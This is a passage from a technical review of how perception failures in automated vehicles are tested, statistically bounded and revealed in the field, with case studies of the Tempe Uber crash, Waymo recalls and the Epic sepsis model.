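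Two models make more strongly correlated errors when they share a sensor. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and found a correlation of 0.71 between their errors. Giving the two networks different architectures or starting weights made practically no difference, while training them on separate data lowered the correlation to 0.58. In another experiment, networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had an error correlation of about 0.25, so different inputs helped more than different designs. The researchers also tried to train networks not to make the same mistakes. At the most extreme setting, the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to roughly 72%. These are toy problems, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

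Changed conditions can raise the correlation just when the vehicle needs the second sensor. Dense fog, for example, impairs both camera and lidar. Redundancy works well in low sun, which blinds a camera but leaves radar unaffected. Cao and colleagues could not include weather or light in their analysis, so their correlations may be too low for a foggy night. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults that arise before the software combines the sensor data, such as frozen or delayed frames. These faults may make the combined picture wrong even though each sensor recorded the scene correctly.

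### Where each measure stops working

The table gives one recent result for each measure, not always the largest gain reported. The results come from different tasks and metrics, so they are not a basis for ranking the measures.

| Measure | Root cause it addresses | Evidence of its effect | Condition under which the effect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted data collection | Rare or missing cases | Bicycle score up from 7.5 to 11.2 with the same amount of data (Tsujimoto) | Nobody knows which case to search for |
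| Synthetic data | Rare or missing cases | Motorcycle score up by 4.0% (*SynthDrive*) | The generated images do not suit the detector, as with road traffic in the test by Félix and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | Sensitivity to small input changes | 46.7% of attacked images classified correctly, at a cost of 8.5 points on ordinary ones (Bunzel) | The alterations are much larger than those used in training |
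| Temperature scaling | Uncalibrated scores | Calibration error down from 4.16% to 1.14% (*Target-Agnostic Calibration*) | The inputs differ from the calibration data, as under cloud |
| Uncertainty estimates | Too little evidence for a particular output | Ranking value of 0.960 for errors among detections (*Evidential Deep Learning*) | The detector returns no box, or is wrong with high confidence |
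| Out-of-distribution detection | Distributional shift | Recall on sketches up from 24.9% to 34.1% among accepted images (Zimmermann and colleagues) | The detector fails on familiar inputs |
| Monitor trained on misses | Any cause that leaves a trace in the detector's internal activity | Recall up from 64.3% to 84.5% among accepted images, with 5% false alarms (Zimmermann and colleagues) | Conditions differ from the monitor's own training; in bad weather, most of the gain is lost |
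| Checks over time | Sensitivity to small input changes between frames | False alarms down from 82% to 76% when a monitor catches 95% of frames with a miss (Yatbaz and colleagues) | The miss outlasts the tracker's memory, or the detector never found the person |
| Redundant sensors | Weaknesses specific to one sensor or its model | Missed pedestrians down from 50.8% to 37.1% (Cao and colleagues) | The same object or weather defeats both sensors |

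## What test results establish about the remaining failure rate

Adding a camera to the lidar reduced the share of missed pedestrians from 50.8% to 37.1%, but a manufacturer also has to show how many failures remain with all its measures in place. In the pedestrian example, the limit is 50 uncaught errors per million encounters. Testers have to collect enough encounters to make a rate above the limit implausible.

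### How many trials a claim requires

Let p be the probability that the vehicle fails in an encounter. It gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n independent encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. For a claim at 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a vehicle at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The required number of failure-free trials is therefore

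n ≈ 3 / p.

For a limit of 50 failures per million, p is 0.00005 and n is about 60,000. The 95% is the share of vehicles exactly at the limit that the test would reject, not the probability that a vehicle that passes is within the limit. The remaining one in 20 vehicles at the limit would pass by luck.

A failure during the test does not rule out the claim, but the testers then need more encounters to support it.

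| Failures in the test | Encounters needed to claim at most 50 per million | Failure rate measured in that test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 0 per million |
| 1 | 95,000 | 11 per million |
| 2 | 126,000 | 16 per million |
| 5 | 210,000 | 24 per million |
| 10 | 339,000 | 29 per million |

The team has to choose a row before it starts the test. If it extends the test after every failure until the results are good enough, a vehicle with too high a failure rate gets several chances to pass.

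A vehicle with a failure rate below the permitted limit can still fail the test. A vehicle with half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 60,000 encounters without a failure, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to aim for a rate well below the limit or plan for a longer test.

### From encounters to kilometres

Developers usually measure accident rates by distance driven. If collisions happen at random, on average once every D kilometres, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/D), which falls to 5% when d is about three times D.

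If human drivers have a collision once every 3.85 million kilometres on average, testers need about 11.6 million kilometres without a collision to show that an automated vehicle does at least as well. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day at an average of 40 km/h, would take about 290 days to cover that distance.

Fatal accidents are far rarer. Åsljung (2022) notes in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* that they may occur less than once every 100 million kilometres with human drivers, and that driving such distances before every release "does not scale well". The same hundred cars would need more than 20 years to cover 300 million kilometres.

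*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the "Approval Trap". A manufacturer falls into it by building the vehicle first and then trying to prove its safety through field testing alone.

### What the calculation assumes

The usual statistical model treats failures as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently and at a constant average rate. Åsljung (2017) explains in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* that this model is the basis of the "proven in use" argument in ISO 26262. It requires test driving that matches real use and a large amount of new data for each new version of the system.

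A failure-free test can establish much less than it seems to if the test driving does not match real use. Suppose only 5% of the 60,000 failure-free encounters, or 3,000, took place at dusk. The test then rules out only failure rates above 1,000 per million at dusk. A delivery fleet that meets 40% of its pedestrians at dusk could have 400 failures per million encounters overall, eight times the limit, without contradicting the test.

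Trials also have to be independent, and successive video frames are not. Suppose the 60,000 trials are video frames of 600 pedestrians, 100 frames each. In the extreme case, the detector finds a given pedestrian either in all 100 frames or in none. The test then contains only 600 independent trials and rules out only failure rates above 0.5%.

The system must not change during the test. If engineers retrain the detector after 50,000 clean encounters, those encounters tested a model that is no longer in the car. The new version is probably similar, but the formula does not account for similarity, and retraining had side effects in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

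The testers must also recognise every failure. If wrong labels hide half of the failures, 60,000 encounters with no recorded failures support an upper limit no lower than 100 failures per million encounters.

### Subjective logic and a traffic-sign example

The formula does not account for doubts about labels or coverage. One way to include them is subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs. It represents a claim by an opinion, which consists of a belief b that the claim is true, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, where b + d + u = 1. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability assumed when there is no evidence, which is usually 0.5.

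With r successes and s failures in a test, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 is a convention that amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. More evidence makes u smaller. Each opinion corresponds to a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is, and an analyst can read off an interval containing, for example, 95% of the area under it.

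Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, applied this to a network that recognises traffic signs. The network is meant for a highway pilot that hands control back to the driver at construction sites, so missing a construction sign is dangerous. It recognised 470 of the 480 test images of such signs, a recall of 98%. The resulting opinion is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004). Herd and Burton give a 95% interval from 0.956 to 0.991 and suggest using the lower end as a cautious estimate.

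They then include doubts about the network's calibration through trust discounting. This operation treats the second measurement as a degree of trust in the first. If t is the belief that the network is well calibrated, the discounted opinion about recall is

belief = t × b, disbelief = t × d, uncertainty = 1 − t × (b + d).

Whatever belief and disbelief lose becomes uncertainty. After this step, Herd and Burton give a lower end of 94%.

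Two of the printed figures do not follow from the paper's formulas. The first is the uncertainty of the calibration opinion, printed as 0.0002. The test contained 480 construction signs, so the formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. The printed value is roughly what the formula gives for all 12,629 test images, so the researchers may have used the wrong count. With the formula's value, t is 0.991 instead of 0.995.

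The second is the interval. For 470 successes and 10 failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.962 to 0.989, but the printed interval matches a 99% one. Two related publications support this reading. *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, a summary by Fraunhofer IKS, where Herd and Burton worked, gives lower ends of 96% and about 95% for the same example. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) reports a 95% lower bound of 96.4% for a similar test with 500 successes and 10 failures.

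| Opinion about recall | Uncertainty | Lower end, 95% interval | Lower end, 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.004 | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| Discounted with the printed calibration figures | 0.008 | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Discounted with the figures from the formula | 0.013 | 94.3% | 92.9% |

The two errors nearly cancel out, so "about 94%" is a fair 95% bound. The recalculation also shows that discounting for less than 1% distrust in the calibration removes two thirds of the evidence, because an uncertainty of 0.013 corresponds to about 155 test images.

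It is debatable whether calibration should affect recall in this way. Herd and Burton argue that a badly calibrated model may misclassify more images, but recall counts only hits and misses, and temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence without changing either. The calculation also counts the ten missed signs twice, as misses and as calibration errors.

Coverage of the operating domain has a much larger effect. Herd and Burton vary the assumed share of relevant combinations of conditions, such as fog in the evening on a wet road, that the dataset contains. The printed lower end falls from 91% at 99% coverage to 70% at 90% coverage, where the lower end of a true 95% interval would be roughly 78%.

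This is lower than a simple worst case would suggest. If the missing tenth of the combinations made up a tenth of all encounters, and the network missed every sign in them, its recall would still be 88%. The missing combinations could be more common than that, but the calculation does not model how common they are. It only reduces the weight of the evidence, so the result reflects lower confidence in that evidence and does not predict recall in the missing conditions. Herd and Burton say that empirical work is still needed to establish how well such distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

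### A large test that misses its target

Even a much larger test can fail to show that a requirement is met if there is enough reason to distrust its evidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses subjective logic to judge how confidently test evidence shows that a function meets a safety requirement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a function passes 39,800 tests and fails 200, a success rate of 99.5% against a target of 98%. Sampling error alone is very unlikely to hide a true rate below the target, because the 95% interval for these counts starts above 99.4%.

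Suppose that doubts about the labels and about how well the tests represent real use add up to a distrust of 1.5%. Trust discounting then lowers the estimate to about 98.8%. The 40,000 tests count as only about 130, and the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 96%. The estimate still exceeds the target, but its lower bound does not, so the test does not establish that the function meets the requirement. Running another 40,000 tests with the same labels and the same selection of scenes would barely raise the lower bound. To raise it, the developers would have to check the labels or show that the scenes match real use.

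The estimate of 98.8% also depends on the base rate of 0.5, which treats the distrusted part of the evidence as a coin toss. With a base rate of 0.9, the same calculation would give 99.4%. A safety case that includes such a figure needs to state the base rate and justify it.

### Extrapolating from near-collisions

A manufacturer can avoid some of the test driving if it knows something about how collisions arise. One approach applies extreme value theory to near-collisions, which are much more common than collisions. Engineers use this theory to estimate, for example, how high a sea wall must be to withstand the next 100 years, from only ten years of measurements. They fit a curve to the highest water levels so far and extend it to levels nobody has recorded.

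For vehicles, the counterpart of the water level is a measure of how close a situation came to a collision. In the 2017 thesis, Åsljung compared two kinds of measure and found that the one based on the point at which a collision becomes unavoidable gave more credible estimates. Åsljung then applied the method to 250,000 km of human driving and compared the result with crash statistics. The estimates were credible but depended on how many events were fitted. Fitting only the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributed to their being trained test drivers. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the approach to field data from Volvo cars and adds a more systematic way to choose which events count as extreme.

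The extrapolation assumes that collisions are more severe versions of near-collisions. This is plausible when a driver brakes a little too late, but less so when a detector never registers a pedestrian, because the vehicle may then go straight from apparently normal driving to an impact. If the closeness measure relies on the same detector, the vehicle will not record a near-collision with a pedestrian the detector missed. The method therefore seems better suited to errors in keeping a distance than to failures to detect people.

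### Dividing the input space into regions

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* estimates reliability separately for small regions of the input space. If region k makes up a share w_k of real use and the classifier fails there at a rate λ_k, the overall failure rate is

λ = the sum of w_k × λ_k over all regions.

This weighting by frequency of use is the same as in the safety contract, but it applies to regions instead of single inputs. Testers can therefore collect as many dusk encounters as they need and use the weights to correct for any excess over the natural frequency.

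Dividing the inputs into regions does not by itself add evidence, however. Suppose that 60,000 failure-free encounters fall evenly into ten regions. The 6,000 encounters in each region support an upper limit of 500 failures per million, and the weighted sum of the ten limits is also 500 per million, compared with 50 for the pooled data. This sum is too pessimistic because all ten regions are unlikely to be at their limits at once, but separate estimates still need more data than a single pooled one.

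Developers can run fewer tests only if they know more about the regions. If robustness analysis shows that the classifier gives the same right answer throughout a region, a few tests there can replace thousands. The developers then have to assume that they know how often each region occurs in use, that all inputs in a region have the same right answer, and that the regions cover everything the vehicle will meet. These assumptions are reasonable for a classifier with a handful of measured inputs, but much harder to defend for camera images, because no one can list all the regions in which a pedestrian might appear.

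### Redundancy in BMW's approach

Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They criticise ISO 21448 for asking manufacturers to break down the vehicle's risk limit into targets for its components without explaining how. They address this by designing the system with redundant parts, measuring the uncertainty of each part, and calculating the risk for the whole vehicle by simulation.

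A simplified example shows how much testing this could save. A camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them find one. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the limited sample, the researchers estimate the miss rates as

p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002, p₃ = 3/1002.

If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

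p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 per million. Testers who treated the whole system as a black box would need about 100,000 failure-free stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. Both numbers refer to a best estimate. To claim 11 per million at 95% confidence, black-box testers would need about 270,000 failure-free stops.

The saving depends almost entirely on the sensors' misses being independent. If the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of only 0.01, the failure rate would be roughly 35 to 67 per million, depending on how often all three sensors miss the same person. That is up to six times the original estimate and may exceed the limit of 50. Cao and colleagues measured correlations of at least 0.16 between camera and lidar.

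The 1,000 encounters are too few to show whether the sensors fail independently. Even at 67 failures per million, testers would expect to see two sensors miss the same pedestrian only once in about 15,000 encounters. To check independence by counting these joint misses, they would therefore need much of the testing that the design was supposed to avoid. They can look for common causes directly, for example by testing all three sensors in fog or with children half hidden by parked cars. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in what they call a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent performance. They also warn that they chose their examples for clarity, which makes the examples somewhat less realistic.

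### Estimates by driving situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) combines subjective logic with a division of the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night. It assigns each situation a separate opinion about whether the component works. The evidence can come from running the component in "shadow mode", where it processes real sensor data without controlling the vehicle.

The vehicle may be unable to determine exactly which situation it is in, so the method divides the evidence among the possible situations. If the component fails when there is an 80% chance of rain, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain record and 0.2 to the dry one. It then weights the opinion for each situation by how often that situation occurs and combines them into an overall estimate.

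The researchers trained a recent YOLO detector on BDD100K and counted how many people it found in the validation images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain at night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

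The overall figure looks very certain because it is based on 24,650 people, but only 22 of them were in fog at dawn or dusk, so it doesn't measure how the detector performs in those conditions. The 95% interval for those 22 runs from about 10% to 44%. If they count as independent trials, we can conclude that the detector does much worse in such fog, but not how much worse. They may have appeared together in only a few images, in which case the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

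The combined estimate is also 65.3%, but it has 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total. By the usual conversion, it is as precise as an estimate from about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty comes from the poorly tested situations and from doubt about how often each situation occurs.

For very rare situations, the estimate depends mostly on the method's conventions. The test images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. Simple counting gives a recall of 0%, while CUBICS gives 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 33% comes from the base rate, so the useful result is the high uncertainty.

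A developer can use such a table to decide where to test next, or to exclude fog at dawn until more data exist. This is a better use of test drives than adding more sunny afternoons. Herd and colleagues do not measure how many kilometres the method would save, though, and it needs several assumptions of its own:

- The failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. In fact, misses may cluster among people in dark clothes, which the situations do not distinguish.
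- The weather and light records are correct. When the researchers assigned clear-day results to fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose, and small amounts were enough because there was so little real evidence.
- Old evidence stays valid. The method never discounts it, so results from before a change in the model's performance can make the estimate overconfident.
- The list of situations is complete. A condition that nobody listed has no effect on the result.

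Defining situations more finely makes the first assumption more realistic but leaves less test data for each situation. Ten conditions with four possible values each produce more than a million situations, most of which would contain no test data.

### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

In 2017, Graydon and Holloway investigated proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments. According to Herd and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway showed that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes, and that users must understand how their choice of evidence affects the result.

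An example from Herd, Zacchi and Burton's own paper illustrates the problem. They turn the safety contract into a calculation with three inputs: whether the assumptions hold, whether the function works if they do, and whether the vehicle stays safe if they do not. In their traffic-sign example, the assumptions about the camera and the weather hold with an expected probability of 91.1%, and the function then works with 97.9%. Nothing is known about what happens otherwise, so the paper gives this input an uncertainty of 1 and an expected value of 50%. Ordinary probability would combine the three as

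0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936.

The paper's result of 98% depends on supposing that the vehicle also stays safe about 98% of the time when the assumptions fail. The method apparently uses a base rate derived from the case in which the assumptions hold, so knowing nothing about how safe the vehicle is when they fail does not lower the expected value. The lower bound does fall, from 96.4% for recall alone to 89.6%, but with a base rate of 50% it would be about 80%. A reader could not discover this dependence on the base rate from the final figures alone.

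Another objection is that nobody measured the input for the assumptions. The researchers converted the judgement "very likely true with high confidence" into the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). The three decimal places make this look like a measurement, but another engineer might have chosen "likely" and obtained a different result.

Some confidence figures are not probabilities. Herd and Burton describe a technique that scores a claim by the proportion of known doubts that developers have eliminated. A score of three out of five does not mean that the claim is 60% likely to be true, and developers could raise the score by listing more doubts that are easy to dismiss.

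Supporters reply that purely verbal arguments depend on the same judgements but leave them unstated. Herd and colleagues point out that when a safety case mixes test results with qualitative reasoning, the level of remaining risk is often unclear and depends on expert opinion. A calculation at least requires the experts to write their opinion down, so others can change it and see how the result changes. In the traffic-sign example, the calculation shows that doubts about coverage lower the bound far more than doubts about calibration do, which is useful to know even if neither bound is accurate.

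Using such a bound to decide whether a vehicle may be released is harder to justify. Researchers would have to calculate 95% intervals for many components before release, then check whether about 95% of the intervals contained the components' failure rates in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) already moves the calculation into operation, when the data for such a check would be collected.

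## What crashes, recalls and field data reveal

Once a system is in use, its failures test the assumptions in its safety case. A crash investigation can reconstruct one failure second by second. Recall filings cover a whole fleet, usually in a few paragraphs, and crash statistics show how the system's overall crash record compares with that of human drivers.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

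The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her from then on. The table shows how the system classified her and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
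| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and a goal typical of its class. It could give a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and so lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

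The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The late prediction left the car too little distance to stop within its automatic braking limits. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and moving at 20 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a steady deceleration of 20² / (2 × 74), or about 2.7 m/s², which is ordinary braking. At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained, and stopping would have taken more than 8 m/s². Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its build-up to 5 m/s² per second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their limit.

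The system then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms. The software was supposed to use that time to verify the hazard and look for another path, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and planned only a gentle slowdown, because it was not designed to brake fully just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

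Several causes lay in the specification, which omitted the case of a person crossing mid-block, discarded an object's history when its class changed, and restricted emergency braking. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency in perception. It would have mattered less if the software had kept the object's history, a change Uber later made.

Other causes were operational. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, and the lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works). It also cited the pedestrian's crossing and weak state oversight.

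Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo specified the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph. The real car was travelling slightly faster than that at the point where the simulated brakes came on.

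Earlier driving had given little warning. Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 900,000 km. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. A team that looked only at past incidents would have had no reason to examine mid-block crossings.

### A software update and stopped school buses

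Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the behaviour in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

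Waymo's software had long contained a function that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025, which left the function unchanged but altered its input, the predictions of what other road users intend to do. A car waiting for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Retraining had a similar side effect in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

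Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the mechanism the same month. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritise waiting for the bus over not obstructing it. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

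The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until the cars reliably obeyed the law. Waymo declined and relied on its software changes, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The behaviour recurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

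To a bystander, the January event would have looked like those of the previous autumn, but its immediate cause was different. The car had stopped and requested remote assistance, and the human assistant gave the wrong response. The November update could not have prevented this kind of human error. Remote assistance is an operation-time measure, and its diagnostic coverage has to be measured like that of any other.

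In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Both statements can be true, but the lack of citations is weak evidence that the recall worked, since someone must record and report a violation before a citation can be issued.

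### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. The perception system had provided the relevant information but the car responded to it wrongly, so more training images of floods would not have addressed the failure described in the filing.

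Waymo reacted the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the filing in May.

A restriction of this kind works quickly, but the company eventually wants to lift it, and the freeway recalls show how hard it is to know when. The first of them, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and describes this sequence:

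- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognise and respond to closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- From 16 June, Waymo installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

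In autumn the cars entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

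The other recall filed that day concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the car stopped treating the order as valid once the officer was out of sight, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already acquired. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it.

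The same question about remedies has arisen with driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings meant to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot steers. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, after cars that had already received it crashed.

Another open case may involve a problem of specification. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries. Even detecting the child as soon as he or she became visible might not have prevented the collision, so investigators also have to consider how slowly a car should pass a school at drop-off time.

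### The sepsis model

Outsiders could directly measure the performance of one model offered to hospitals. The model repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed it on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems.

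*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The probability that a patient with sepsis scored higher than one without was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). Epic, the model's developer, had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

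| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of stays with sepsis, and only 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so it benefited clinicians even less than its detection rate suggests.

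One possible reason is that the inputs to Epic's model included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis. A model can score well by detecting that suspicion, but it then gives doctors little new information. For early warning, this is a spurious correlation, and the score in Epic's own evaluation would not reveal it.

Epic revised the model in 2022. In October of that year, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The figures from Michigan therefore apply to the older version. A hospital that uses the new version needs to measure how well it performs there, because the advice to retrain locally implies that results from other hospitals may not apply.

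### How often robotaxis crash

These cases don't show how dangerous the systems are overall. Human drivers also pass school buses and enter closed lanes, but their errors don't lead to recalls. Comparing the risks requires crash counts and distance driven for both the systems and human drivers, on similar roads.

The most detailed peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made an independent comparison over about 50 million miles, summarised in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive reports the IIHS rates as 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's own newer figures reached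 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

| Source | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| IIHS | Any police-reportable crash | 68% | 60% to 76% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |
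| Waymo, to June 2026 | Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The last three intervals are calculated from the published counts and treat the human rate as exact, which makes them slightly too narrow. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Even the upper end of the interval for three crashes is far below 58, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

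Differences in how people count crashes are a larger concern than chance. Human drivers do not report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in all injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes and says this accounts for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that cause injury.

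These corrections shrink the advantage but do not come close to eliminating it. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably crash much less often than human drivers. The result applies to Waymo alone, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data.

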